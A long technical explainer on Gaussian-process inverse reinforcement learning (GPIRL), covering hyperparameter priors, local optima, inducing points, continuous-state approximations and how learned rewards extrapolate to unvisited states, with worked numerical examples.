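$$k(x_i,x_j) = \beta\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sum_k\Lambda_{kk}\big[(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathbf{1}[i\ne j]\big]\right).$$

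"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" fixed the noise at $2\sigma^2 = 0.01$ after finding that learning it made no significant difference. Suppose the kernel ignores the distance to green and has a weight of 0.5 on the distance to blue. Two inducing points at the same distance from blue then have a correlation of 0.9975, and the determinant term is 2.65. Without the noise, their correlation would be 1.

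The noise helps only while at least one feature has a positive weight. As all the weights go to zero, the correlations still approach 1. The noise also does not prevent $\beta$ from shrinking. Its effect depends on the units of the features. A variance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1, which is negligible for a distance measured in cells. If a designer rescales a 32-cell distance to run from 0 to 1, the same noise blurs it by about three cells.

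To close the remaining routes to infinity, Levine and colleagues add a prior on the hyperparameters,

$$-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2}),$$

which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of $K_{uu}^{-1}$. These entries become infinite when one inducing reward determines another. For the two points with unit variance,

$$\operatorname{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2}) = \frac{1}{(1+\rho)^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

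At a correlation of 0.9, the determinant term adds 0.83 and the prior subtracts about 50. At 0.999, the determinant term adds 3.11 and the prior subtracts about 500,000. The prior also keeps $\beta$ from shrinking to zero. For two uncorrelated points with $\beta = 0.01$, the determinant term adds 4.6 and the prior subtracts 10,000.

The prior is strong enough to affect even reasonable kernels. A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring states is often appropriate, but it incurs a penalty of 50 when $\beta=1$. The fit can reduce that penalty to 0.5 by raising $\beta$ to 10, but the gap between the two rewards then has a prior variance of $2 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 2$, the same as for two unrelated options with unit variance. In the two-option example, this would raise the estimated gap from 0.40 back to 1.08, removing the shrinkage that the high correlation was meant to provide. Duplicate inducing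 points can incur a much larger penalty. For two points with identical features and a total feature weight of 0.5, it is about 80,000 at unit variance, so a user should remove duplicates before fitting.

The prior also depends on where the inducing points lie, which is unusual. Levine and colleagues defend this by arguing that the positions are algorithm settings chosen before the fit, whereas in regression they would be data.

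Levine and colleagues' remaining addition is a sparsity penalty, $\log(\Lambda_{kk}+1)$ for each feature, meant to remove features that contribute little. It does not prevent collapse, because it pushes the weights towards zero, one of the directions in which the objective is unbounded. The trace prior has to stop the weights from going too far. The slope of the penalty is 1 at a weight of zero and 0.09 at a weight of 10, so it pushes strongly on small weights and has little effect on large ones. Zhou and colleagues describe fits of GP rewards that instead use an L1 penalty, which has the same slope however large a coefficient becomes. For a coefficient of 10, the L1 penalty is 10 and the logarithmic penalty is only 2.4. Levine and colleagues write that various penalties are suitable and that the logarithmic one gave them the best results.

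The warped kernel needs one more safeguard because its sigmoid is almost flat far from the centre. These flat tails shrink the input noise along with the feature, so distinct points can merge again. The extra setting in the warp adds noise back there. Levine and colleagues give this setting and the sigmoid's scale Gaussian priors with unit variance, and give the centre a gamma prior. Levine and Koltun kept the input noise, the trace prior and the sparsity penalty in their 2012 method for continuous control, which also learns noiseless rewards at inducing points.

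### Searches that stop in the wrong place

An objective that has a maximum can still have several local maxima. Without priors, the joint objective in the two-option example has two regions of attraction, separated by its lowest point at a correlation of about 0.83. A search that climbs steadily from 0.7 moves towards unrelated options and a sensible fit, while one that starts at 0.9 moves towards collapse. The trace prior removes the second region, but with dozens of features and warps the objective can have many others.

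The clearest case is a narrow sigmoid centred on the wrong threshold. The gradient for the centre vanishes, and L-BFGS stops as though it had converged. Levine and colleagues report that they needed random restarts to find a good optimum consistently with the warped kernel, and they expect the problem to be worse with more complex kernels.

A restart procedure repeats the fit from different random starting values and keeps the result with the highest objective. Levine and colleagues describe their scheme in a supplement. If each start has a 30% chance of reaching the good optimum, five independent starts have an 83% chance of reaching it at least once. Computation grows in proportion to the number of starts.

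Restarts help only if the run with the highest objective is a good fit. Without the priors, restarts would make collapse more likely, because a single collapsed run would have a higher objective than all the others.

### Maximise or average?

GP software usually maximises the exact or approximate evidence, combined with a prior on the hyperparameters, as *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) describes. *Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) calls this "max-sum" and joint maximisation "max-max". It argues that the right kernel makes the data probable whatever the hidden function is.

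The same paper describes the two criteria as very similar when the likelihood is Gaussian. Their formulas look alike, but the evidence contains the determinant of the kernel matrix plus the noise, while the joint objective contains the determinant of the kernel matrix alone. For two measured points with unit variance and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant term is at most about 1.95 in the evidence but has no upper limit in the joint objective.

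Dunlop, Helin and Stuart (2019), in *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation*, studied linear measurements of an unknown function with Gaussian noise. They proved that joint maximisation and evidence maximisation both recover the true hyperparameters as data become plentiful and noise disappears, provided the function can reveal those hyperparameters. Evidence maximisation was more robust to noise. These theorems do not cover GPIRL, whose likelihood is not linear or Gaussian, but they suggest that joint maximisation works best with rich, precise data, which a few dozen actions by a fallible expert do not provide.

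Dunlop and colleagues also examined removing the determinant by writing $u = L\xi$, where $LL^\top = K_{uu}$ and the entries of $\xi$ are independent standard Gaussians, and searching over $\xi$ and $\theta$. The posterior distribution is the same, but the change of coordinates cancels the determinant term in its density and so moves the peak. The objective no longer favors collapse, but it also doesn't penalize a large $\beta$. In the two-option example, raising $\beta$ weakens the penalty on the reward gap and adds no penalty of its own, so the estimate drifts to the maximum-likelihood gap of 1.39 and the prior stops having any effect. Dunlop and colleagues proved that in their setting these "whitened" estimates fail to recover the hyperparameters even with unlimited, precise data.

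GPIRL's joint search is simple and fast because each evaluation solves the soft Bellman equations once and then updates the rewards and kernel together. Maximising the evidence would instead require approximating the average over the rewards for each trial kernel. Qiao and Beling could use a Laplace approximation with little computation because their Q-values are linear in the rewards. In GPIRL, this approximation would require finding the best rewards for each kernel, then calculating how the modelled expert's visits to every state change with every inducing reward. If the search over kernels and the search over rewards within it took 30 steps each, the soft Bellman equations would have to be solved about 900 times, although starting each reward search from the previous answer would reduce that number. Another option, which Dilkas (2019) proposed in *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement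 Learning with Gaussian Processes*, is to fit an approximate distribution over the rewards.

*Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) warns that the evidence, too, can have several local optima and overfit when there are many hyperparameters. It can also have flat ridges, along which different settings score almost equally well, so the answer depends heavily on the starting point. According to *Bayesian inference for spatio-temporal spike-and-slab priors* (2015), an approximate evidence may contain no information about some hyperparameters in severely ill-posed problems, and gradient searches can diverge. A weakly informative prior solved this in that paper. IRL is also ill-posed, so switching to the evidence would probably not remove the need for priors, though they could be much weaker than the trace prior.

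### Signs of a bad fit

A collapsed fit is easy to recognise because its rewards are nearly the same everywhere and the average log probability of the demonstrated actions is close to that of random choice, which is −1.61 with five actions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $K_{uu}$ is also worth checking. Two points with a correlation of 0.999 give a ratio of about 2,000, which is harmless. But the trace prior squares the inverse of $K_{uu}$, so its value becomes unreliable in double precision once the ratio reaches roughly $10^8$.

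At an optimum for the rewards, the fitted $u$ equals $K_{ur}\,g$, the kernel-weighted gap between observed and expected visits, so a difference between them shows that the search has not converged. This check does not cover the hyperparameters, so the warps are worth inspecting separately. A very narrow sigmoid whose centre has hardly moved from its starting value is probably stuck.

Several restarts are more informative if the user keeps all the results. Widely different objective values indicate local optima. Similar values with different feature weights suggest a flat ridge. In that case the weights mean little, but the policies may still agree, even in a new environment. Results can also depend on the software. Basak (2021) fitted the same GP model to the same standard test function in several Python packages with default settings and got inconsistent results, even though this was plain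 regression with measured outputs.

Detecting a reward that fits the demonstrations too closely requires a separate check. The user can leave out some complete demonstrations, fit the model to the rest and compute the average log probability of the omitted actions. If that average is much lower than the average for the actions used in the fit, the kernel is probably too flexible, and a stronger sparsity penalty or the plain ARD kernel is worth trying.

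## How does the method cope with large or continuous state spaces?

Each pass through GPIRL's fitting loop inverts the kernel matrix of the inducing points and then solves the soft Bellman equations over every state. Using fewer inducing points speeds up the inversion but not the solver. Problems with very large or continuous state spaces therefore need a likelihood that does not require solving the MDP.

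### How many inducing points?

As Levine and colleagues note, building the matrix $K_{uu}$ takes time proportional to the number of features and to the square of the number of inducing points, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. If every state of a 32 by 32 grid supplies a point, the inversion takes about $1{,}024^3$, or a billion, multiplications. With 128 points, it takes about two million, or 512 times fewer. The only kernel matrix that still depends on the number of states is $K_{ru}$, which has one row per state and one column per inducing point, so this part of the work grows linearly with the number of states.

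One sweep of the solver on this grid takes about 25,600 multiplications, for 1,024 states, five actions and up to five possible next cells per action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the error a millionfold takes 130 sweeps, or about 3.3 million multiplications. Kernel algebra therefore takes most of the computation with 1,024 inducing points, while with 128 points the two take similar amounts. On a grid with ten times as many cells per side, inverting the matrix for 128 points would still take two million multiplications, but the solver would need over 300 million.

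The number of inducing points needed depends on the complexity of the reward. Levine and colleagues remark that two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions. Suppose the reward is 1 within three cells of a blue object and 0 elsewhere, a binary feature marks the inner region, and the kernel gives every other feature a weight of zero. Leaving aside the small input noise, every state in the inner region has the same kernel similarities as an inducing point placed there, so it gets exactly the same reward as that point. Two learned numbers then determine the rewards of all states, however many there are. If the feature is the distance itself, the plain ARD kernel needs more points to follow the jump. The warped kernel can still represent the reward with about two, because it maps the distances within each region to nearly a single value.

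When the reward varies smoothly, the length-scale determines how close together the inducing points must be. If two inducing points differ in one feature by one length-scale, they leave 3% of the prior variance of the reward unexplained at a state midway between them. This rises to 35% at two length-scales and 79% at three. At a spacing of one length-scale, a feature that ranges over five length-scales needs about six points, two such features need a grid of 36, and four need 1,296. Irrelevant features add nothing to this count, because a weight near zero makes the length-scale much longer than the feature's range. However, the user has to place the points before learning from the fit which features are relevant.

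Levine and colleagues chose every state that the demonstrations visit as an inducing point, then added random states up to the desired number. The random states matter because experts deliberately avoid some states. In the police example, a perfect driver never drives fast near the police. If inducing points cover only the other three combinations of speed and police, the kernel computes the fourth reward from those three, which gave 0.5 in the earlier example. The fit could make the fourth combination unattractive only by distorting the other rewards, for example by raising the reward for driving slowly near the police. With a random state in the avoided region, the fit can lower that state's reward separately.

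The rule saves less computation as demonstrations accumulate. The largest objectworld experiment used 128 demonstrations of eight steps, or 1,024 visits. If these visits were spread uniformly at random over the grid, they would cover about 647 of its cells, and the inversion would still take about a quarter of the computation needed with every state. Real demonstrations overlap more because they head for the same rewards, and a user can also drop some of the visited states whose features are nearly identical. Levine and colleagues say the rule worked well in their experiments but call better selection methods from GP regression a promising direction.

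### What the inducing points leave out

GPIRL sets each state's reward to the mean that the inducing points imply. This deterministic approximation comes from the framework in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, where Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) describe each sparse method by the prior it effectively uses. This lets them rank the methods by how closely each approximates the full GP.

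The alternatives differ in how they treat the variance that the inducing points leave unexplained. In the earlier example of a state one length-scale from a single inducing point, the deterministic approximation drops a variance of 0.63. The fully independent approximation (FITC) restores this variance but treats it as independent noise for each state. It therefore gives two neighbouring cells the right individual uncertainties but does not account for their reward estimates probably erring in the same direction.

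The variational approximation keeps the GP prior intact and approximates the posterior instead. It fits a distribution $q(u)$ over the inducing rewards by maximising a lower bound on the log evidence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(r)}\big[\log P(\text{data}\,|\,r)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

The first term is the average fit over rewards drawn from the approximate posterior, and the second measures how far $q(u)$ is from the prior. In GP regression, according to *A Unifying Framework for Gaussian Process Pseudo-Point Approximations using Power Expectation Propagation* (2016), this method has the same posterior as the deterministic approximation, but its training objective also subtracts the total unexplained variance divided by twice the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.1, the state above adds a penalty of $0.63/0.2 \approx 3.2$, so moving an inducing point closer to it improves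 the objective.

That penalty matters when software also optimises the positions of the points. The same paper warns that the deterministic approximation is then prone to overfitting, even with far fewer points than data. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) agrees that the variational objective should be more robust. Learning the positions has since become routine. Leibfried, Dutordoir and colleagues (2020) optimise them along with the hyperparameters in *A Tutorial on Sparse Gaussian Processes and Variational Inference*, and *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026) does so in robot control. But *Efficient Gaussian process learning via subspace projections* (2026) points out that the variational method's additional parameters bias the learned hyperparameters, and that the method saves computation only on sufficiently large data sets.

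GPIRL fixes the positions of its inducing points before the fit, which avoids the danger of optimising them badly. If it moved them, its objective could rise as two points merged and their kernel matrix became singular, and only the trace prior would push them apart. The final positions might then depend more on the balance between these two terms than on the demonstrations.

Switching to one of the other approximations is harder in IRL than in regression. A regression measurement depends on the function's value at one input, so FITC can handle the independent noise one data point at a time. An expert's action depends on the rewards of all the states that might follow, so the integral over rewards has one dimension per state even if the errors in those rewards are independent. The variational bound needs an average log likelihood. An algorithm could estimate this by sampling whole reward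 functions, but it would have to solve the soft Bellman equations for each sample. The deterministic approximation requires only one solution per step, which is a good practical reason to accept the uncertainty it leaves out.

### Replacing the solver with a local approximation

Continuous states make the solver the main obstacle. A robot arm with two joints has a four-dimensional state (an angle and a velocity for each joint). Dividing each dimension into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells, and doing the same for an arm with four joints gives 25.6 billion. Planning inside the learning loop remains a problem for other IRL methods too. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) cites it as the reason sampling from a posterior over rewards takes a lot of computation.

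Levine and Koltun removed the solver in 2012 for deterministic tasks of fixed length. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the demonstrated sequence of actions, written as one long vector of $d$ numbers, and let $R(\mathbf{a})$ be the total reward along the resulting path. The maximum-entropy model gives the sequence a probability density of

$$P(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{e^{R(\mathbf{a})}}{\int e^{R(\tilde{\mathbf{a}})}\,d\tilde{\mathbf{a}}}.$$

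The denominator covers every possible sequence, and evaluating it exactly is what requires a solver. Levine and Koltun replace $R$ in the integral with its second-order expansion around the demonstration,

$$R(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}) \approx R(\mathbf{a}) + (\tilde{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{a})^\top b + \tfrac12(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{a})^\top H(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{a}),$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The integral becomes Gaussian, and the log likelihood is approximately

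$$\tfrac12\,b^\top H^{-1}b + \tfrac12\log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Near a peak of the reward, $H$ is negative definite, so the first term is zero if the demonstration lies at the peak and negative otherwise. The second term is larger for sharper peaks. The best reward therefore has a peak close to the demonstration and as sharp as the expert's errors allow.

As a one-step example of this compromise, a driver chooses a sideways position $a$, measured in metres from the lane centre, and receives a reward of $-\tfrac12 w a^2$. If the driver ends up at 0.5 metres, the gradient there is $-0.5w$ and the second derivative is $-w$, so the log likelihood is $-0.125w + \tfrac12\log w - 0.92$. This equals −1.04 for $w=1$, −0.73 for $w=4$ and −1.53 for $w=16$, with the maximum at $w=4$. A smaller $w$ makes it less likely that the driver would stay this close to the centre, and a larger $w$ makes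 it less likely that the driver would miss the centre by half a metre. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

### Local optimality

The total reward $R(\mathbf{a})$ cancels out of the approximate likelihood, which depends only on the reward's slope and curvature around the path. The demonstration therefore only needs to be better than small variations of itself. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route.

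Suppose two routes have total rewards of 5 and 8, and the reward falls off equally fast around each. Under the full maximum-entropy model, the driver takes the first route only 5% of the time. If a demonstration follows it anyway, fitting that model will raise the reward of whatever distinguishes the first route from the second. The local likelihood doesn't depend on the second route, so fitting it can capture how the driver takes corners without implying that the driver prefers the first route. However, the method also learns nothing from a deliberate choice of route. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods that assume global optimality can extract more information from each demonstration when the assumption is true.

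On the navigation task described earlier, Levine and Koltun compared globally optimal demonstrations with locally optimal ones, which an optimiser produced by improving a random path until no small change helped. Both the linear and the GP version converged to the correct policy with either kind. The maximum-entropy method did not converge to it with locally optimal demonstrations, however many it received, and its discrete grid also introduced errors.

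### Fitting a GP reward without solving the MDP

The GP version needs the gradient and Hessian of the reward, and the squared-exponential kernel provides both in closed form. With $r(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$ as before, where $x_i$ are the inducing points, the derivatives with respect to the features are

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_k} = -\Lambda_{kk}\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_k - x_{ik})\,k(x,x_i),$$

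$$\frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l} = \sum_i \alpha_i\big[\Lambda_{kk}\Lambda_{ll}(x_k-x_{ik})(x_l-x_{il}) - \mathbf{1}[k=l]\,\Lambda_{kk}\big]\,k(x,x_i).$$

The chain rule combines the derivatives of the reward with respect to the features, of the features with respect to the state, and of the state with respect to earlier actions. Levine and Koltun place all the inducing points on the demonstrated paths, which suits the likelihood because it uses the reward only on those paths.

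A path of 100 steps with four joint torques has 400 action values. Solving the linear system for $H^{-1}b$ takes about $400^3$, or 64 million, multiplications, however many states are possible. This number grows with the cube of the path length. Levine and Koltun make the growth linear by dropping the term that contains second derivatives of the dynamics, which amounts to treating the dynamics as linear near the path. The published equation for the state-action derivatives that this version uses has the wrong indices, and Levine and Koltun's project page gives the corrected equation.

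The method uses the logarithm of $|-H|$, which is undefined when that determinant is not positive. This can happen when a demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward. To avoid this in the linear version, Levine and Koltun start with an artificial feature that curves downwards everywhere, double its weight until every path lies on a peak, and then gradually reduce the weight to zero. Features must also have derivatives, which rules out the yes-or-no features of the objectworld. The method does not handle randomness in the environment or tasks without a fixed length.

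On robot arms with more than two joints, discretisation became intractable for the maximum-entropy method. The computing time of both of Levine and Koltun's versions grew modestly with the number of joints, and the learned rewards did not get noticeably worse.

Levine and Koltun also tested the GP version on human driving in a continuous simulator, where the driver controlled the accelerator, brakes and steering. It learned from 13-second demonstrations of three driving styles. For each style, they compared drives that were optimal under the learned reward with held-out human drives from the same starting positions. The last two columns give the time spent within two car-lengths of another car.

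| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind a car (s) | Time close in front of a car (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned reward | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned reward | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned reward | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

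The three styles are easy to tell apart, and the first two match the human speeds to within 1%. The learned tailgater exaggerates the human's behavior. It drives 15% slower, spends more time close behind other cars and never gets in front of one. These drivers' true rewards are unknown, so the table can only show that the learned rewards reproduce some visible habits, which is weaker evidence than a low expected value difference.

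Later methods for continuous problems estimate the denominator by sampling paths. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits guided cost learning, a 2016 method, with bringing maximum-entropy IRL to high-dimensional continuous control by reweighting the sampled paths. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) generate the samples by solving an optimal control problem, because such paths are more informative than random ones and fewer are needed. Neither method uses a kernel, but both need only the total reward of each path, which a GP could supply.

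### Learning values and subtracting

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, avoid the solver by changing what the GP represents. They place it on

$$f(s) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value, counted from the next state onwards. In the three-cell corridor, $f$ is 10 on green, 9 on blue and 8.1 on white, the ordinary state values from the first section. The Q-value of an action is then the average of $f$ over the possible next states, and the reward follows by subtraction:

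$$r(s) = f(s) - \gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,f(s').$$

For blue, this gives $9 - 0.9\times10 = 0$, as it should. Any function $f$ satisfies the optimality equation for some reward, so the algorithm can adjust $f$ freely without solving the equation. It fits $f$ with GPIRL's prior, inducing points and deterministic approximation, and assumes the expert picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a scaled Q-value. The likelihood involves only the states the expert could have reached in one step from a visited state, so the learner needs transition probabilities only from visited states.

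Placing the GP on values is a problem because a state's value depends on its surroundings. The blue cell next to green has a value of 9, while the earlier blue cell, with nine white cells between it and green, has a value of 3.49. If floor colour is the only feature, a GP on values must give both cells the same $f$, although a GP on rewards could correctly give both a reward of 0. Levine and Koltun had objected to an earlier method that learned values directly, because good features for values are hard to construct and do not carry over to other environments. A cell's coordinates, for example, would help within one building but not in the next. A user could instead compute the rewards by subtraction and then fit a second GP to them, which is ordinary regression.

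Subtraction also magnifies errors. If the fit overestimates the value of green by 5%, giving 10.5, the inferred reward of blue falls from 0 to −0.45. That error is almost half the true difference in reward between blue and green.

Li and Burdick timed one gradient step on objectworlds of different sizes:

| States | Maximum entropy (s) | GP on $f$ (s) | Neural network for $f$ (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
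| 225 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2,025 | 475 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 9,025 | 20,942 | 12.4 | 3.3 |

With 9,025 states, the GP took 12 seconds and the maximum-entropy method took almost six hours. That gap exaggerates the benefit of avoiding the solver. Solving the soft Bellman equations for 9,025 states takes about 30 million multiplications, by the same count as for the 32 by 32 grid, and a modern computer does that many in under a second. The maximum-entropy program was probably inefficient, and Li and Burdick caution that the implementation may affect the times. The GP's times are more informative. They grew 5.3-fold while the number of states grew 4.5-fold, so the method scales roughly linearly.

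There is less evidence that the GP finds good rewards in large state spaces. Li and Burdick compared its accuracy with that of other methods on a 5 by 5 grid. They used only a neural network, not the GP, on an 80 by 80 grid and on an 80,000-state clinical model of how patients with spinal cord injuries shifted their weight. One reason they give is that the GP depends on its inducing points, and they had no general rule for choosing them.

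*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate the expert's policy and regression to estimate the corresponding Q-values, then derives the reward from the two. Because many rewards fit the same policy, the user has to add a constraint, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state. The method works with any regression technique, so it could use a GP, and its guarantees cover large action spaces.

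### Many agents, few states

Recent kernel methods for mean-field games, by Anahtarci and colleagues and Alkır and colleagues, can handle many agents. Adding agents requires no extra computation because the algorithm always solves an MDP for one typical agent, but the number of states still matters as much as it does for GPIRL.

In Anahtarci and colleagues' traffic game, the kernel reward had an error of 0.10%, against 11.60% for the linear one. But the kernel reward has twelve parameters, and the game has only eight state-action pairs (four congestion levels and two routes), each with its own kernel function. The experiment also used the expert's exact policy rather than a sample of trips. The nearly perfect fit here shows that the optimiser works, but it is little evidence of how the kernel would generalise in a large problem.

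The fit also keeps the traffic distribution fixed at its observed value, so the demonstrations cannot show how drivers' preferences would change if the roads became busier, even though the distribution is an input to the kernel.

The convergence proofs become less helpful as agents grow more patient, because the guaranteed step size in Anahtarci and colleagues' formula shrinks roughly with the cube of $1-\gamma$. At their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.00026, but their experiment converged with a step size of 0.003, more than ten times larger. Alkır and colleagues kept their step size within their guaranteed limit in a game where customers choose between two service providers. That game also has four states and eight kernel functions. Their algorithm took 80,000 steps, solving a soft Bellman equation at each, and its largest error in any action probability was 0.065.

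## What reward does it predict for states nobody visited?

GPIRL learns how the reward depends on features, so it can predict a reward for every state of any environment with the same features, including states no expert entered. Levine and colleagues claim this only "within the domain of the features" and do not define where that domain ends, but in practice the kernel determines the limit. A new state that matches an inducing point on every heavily weighted feature gets almost the same reward as that point. A state far from all the inducing points gets a reward close to zero, the prior mean, regardless of what the demonstrations showed.

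### How quickly the prediction returns to zero

If the model has a single inducing point with a reward of 2, a kernel variance of 1 and one feature with a relevance weight of 1, the predicted reward at distance $d$ from that point has mean $2e^{-d^2/2}$ and variance $1-e^{-d^2}$.

| Distance | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | almost 1 |

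GPIRL plans with only the mean, so it treats the state at distance 3 the same as a state whose reward the demonstrations showed to be near zero. The two states differ in variance, which a more cautious policy could use.

This behaviour, called mean reversion, is common to all GPs with a local kernel. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates it by training a GP with a squared-exponential kernel on fifteen noisy points between −1 and 1, drawn from a straight line plus a cosine wave. The GP's prediction returns to zero many correlation lengths outside that interval, even though the true function keeps climbing. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* calls a nonzero mean or a non-local kernel essential for robust predictions that far from the data.

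A state can be far away without having an extreme value on any feature, because the kernel adds up the differences across features. If a state differs by one length-scale on each of ten relevant features from an inducing point with a reward of 2, its predicted reward is $2e^{-5}$, or about 0.01. Each feature value may be familiar and only the combination new, such as driving fast near the police. The prediction can also drop between known states. Halfway between two inducing points that both have a reward of 2 and lie four length-scales apart, it is 0.54.

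### Features that never varied

The opposite error occurs when the kernel ignores a feature that matters. Suppose one feature is the depth of water on the floor, and every demonstration took place in a dry building. The demonstrations then contain no information about the weight on water depth, and the sparsity penalty pulls that weight towards zero.

The robot now enters a flooded corridor where the water is three units deep but every other feature matches the inducing point. If the weight on water depth is 1, the predicted reward is 0.02 with a variance of almost 1. If the weight is 0, the predicted reward is 2 with a variance of 0, the same as for the dry corridor, so the variance doesn't reveal the error. A user can catch this before planning by listing the features that were constant in the training environment and checking whether they vary in the new one.

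### Unknown states look average

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged (except in tasks that can end early, where ending the run stops the agent from collecting the constant), so the demonstrations contain no information about where zero lies among the rewards. The constant still matters because the GP predicts zero for unknown states regardless of it, so changing the constant changes how those states compare with known ones.

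In the earlier two-option example with uncorrelated rewards, the fit gave A a reward of 0.54 and B a reward of −0.54. Lowering both by 5, to −4.46 and −5.54, would fit the ten choices equally well. A distant option C has a predicted reward of 0 in either case, so it ranks between A and B under the original rewards but is more than 4 above both under the lowered ones.

GPIRL would never produce the shifted numbers, because the prior penalises large rewards. When every state supplies an inducing point, the kernel weights $\alpha_j$ of the fitted reward equal the gaps between observed and expected visits, which sum to zero. The reward consists of upward and downward bumps that balance exactly, so zero normally lies somewhere among the known rewards. In effect, GPIRL treats an unfamiliar state as about average.

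That assumption suits the objectworld, where a cell far from the coloured objects has a true reward of zero, between the positive and negative rewards found near them. It would suit a highway less well if the unfamiliar states were off the road.

This prediction causes trouble when all the known rewards within reach are negative, because every unknown state then looks better than all of them. This can happen even though the fit balanced the rewards in the training environment. Suppose a new building has many cells like B, none like A, and one unfamiliar cell at the far end, perhaps the top of a staircase. Staying on a B cell gives a reward of −0.54 per step forever. Walking to the unfamiliar cell gives −0.54 per step on the way and a predicted reward of zero per step after that, so the optimal policy is to walk there, however long the corridor. The same problem arises if a designer fixes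 some of the inducing rewards by hand and makes them all negative, since the GP still predicts zero for anything unfamiliar.

The same problem arises in other IRL methods. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) examines methods that average over a prior on rewards to choose a policy for a new environment. It argues that the usual priors either rely on domain knowledge or are biased about which policies the expert might demonstrate. GPIRL's zero mean is a substantive assumption about the reward in every state the demonstrations leave out, rather than a neutral choice.

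### Changing the default

A different prior mean seems the obvious cure. With a mean of $m$, the prediction in the one-point example becomes

$$m + (2-m)\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

Setting $m=-1$ gives predicted rewards of 0.82, −0.59 and −0.97 at distances 1, 2 and 3, so states far from the measured one now have negative predicted rewards. In regression, changing $m$ would be enough to achieve this, because the measured value of 2 stays fixed.

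In GPIRL, setting a constant prior mean before the fit has no effect on behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the fit shifts every inducing reward by the same amount as the mean. The rewards of known and unknown states then shift together, and the policy stays the same in every environment. To affect behaviour, the user has to change the mean after the fit, with the inducing rewards held fixed, or use a mean that varies with the features.

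Lowering the mean after the fit makes the robot avoid anything new, even if it is harmless. It also changes rewards in the training environment, since a state two length-scales from the nearest inducing point gets most of its reward from the default. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), an IRL method that learns from a fixed data set, applies pessimism to the values instead of the rewards. It learns a Q-function with a penalty on overestimates for states and actions outside the data.

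A linear component in the kernel lets a trend continue beyond the data. Suppose the robot has now been in shallow water, and the inducing rewards are −1 at a depth of 1 cm and −2 at 2 cm. With a squared-exponential kernel of unit variance and a length-scale of 1 cm, the prediction at 5 cm is −0.02. The robot would rather stand in 5 cm of water than in 1 cm. Now add a linear term:

$$k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2} + x\,x'.$$

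With the linear term, the prediction at 5 cm drops to −4.0, close to the −5 that a straight line through the two rewards would give. The variance rises from about 1 to 5.9, which is reasonable for a prediction so far from the data. A true reward of −5 would now be less than half a standard deviation from the prediction, compared with five standard deviations under the original kernel.

A linear term can extend a trend too far, though. If the feature were speed and the inducing rewards were +1 and +2 at speeds of 1 and 2, the same kernel would predict a reward of about 40 at a speed of 50. A planner would then choose the highest speed the car could reach. Predictions that return to zero at least limit the reward assigned to untested states. A linear term is therefore safest for features whose effect has a known direction, such as the depth of water.

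### Why good demonstrations say little about bad states

Neither remedy adds information about the states that experts avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) starts from this problem. Experts spend their time in high-reward regions, so the learned reward is inaccurate elsewhere. For example, a good driver almost never heads for the side of the road, so recordings of good driving rarely show how to recover.

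The states an expert avoids still provide evidence about the reward. If GPIRL's modelled expert would visit a state that the real expert does not, the gradient lowers that state's reward. This effect fades once the reward is low enough that the modelled expert avoids the state too. GPIRL can therefore learn that a state is worse than the alternatives without learning how much worse.

Demonstrations are weak evidence about how bad an unchosen option is. Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 0 and −2. An expert who follows the maximum-entropy model picks A 87% of the time, B 12% and C 1.6%, so there is an 85% chance that ten choices include no C. If C's reward were −4, that chance would be 98%, so seeing no C does little to distinguish a reward of −2 from −4. That difference matters in a new building that has B and C but no A.

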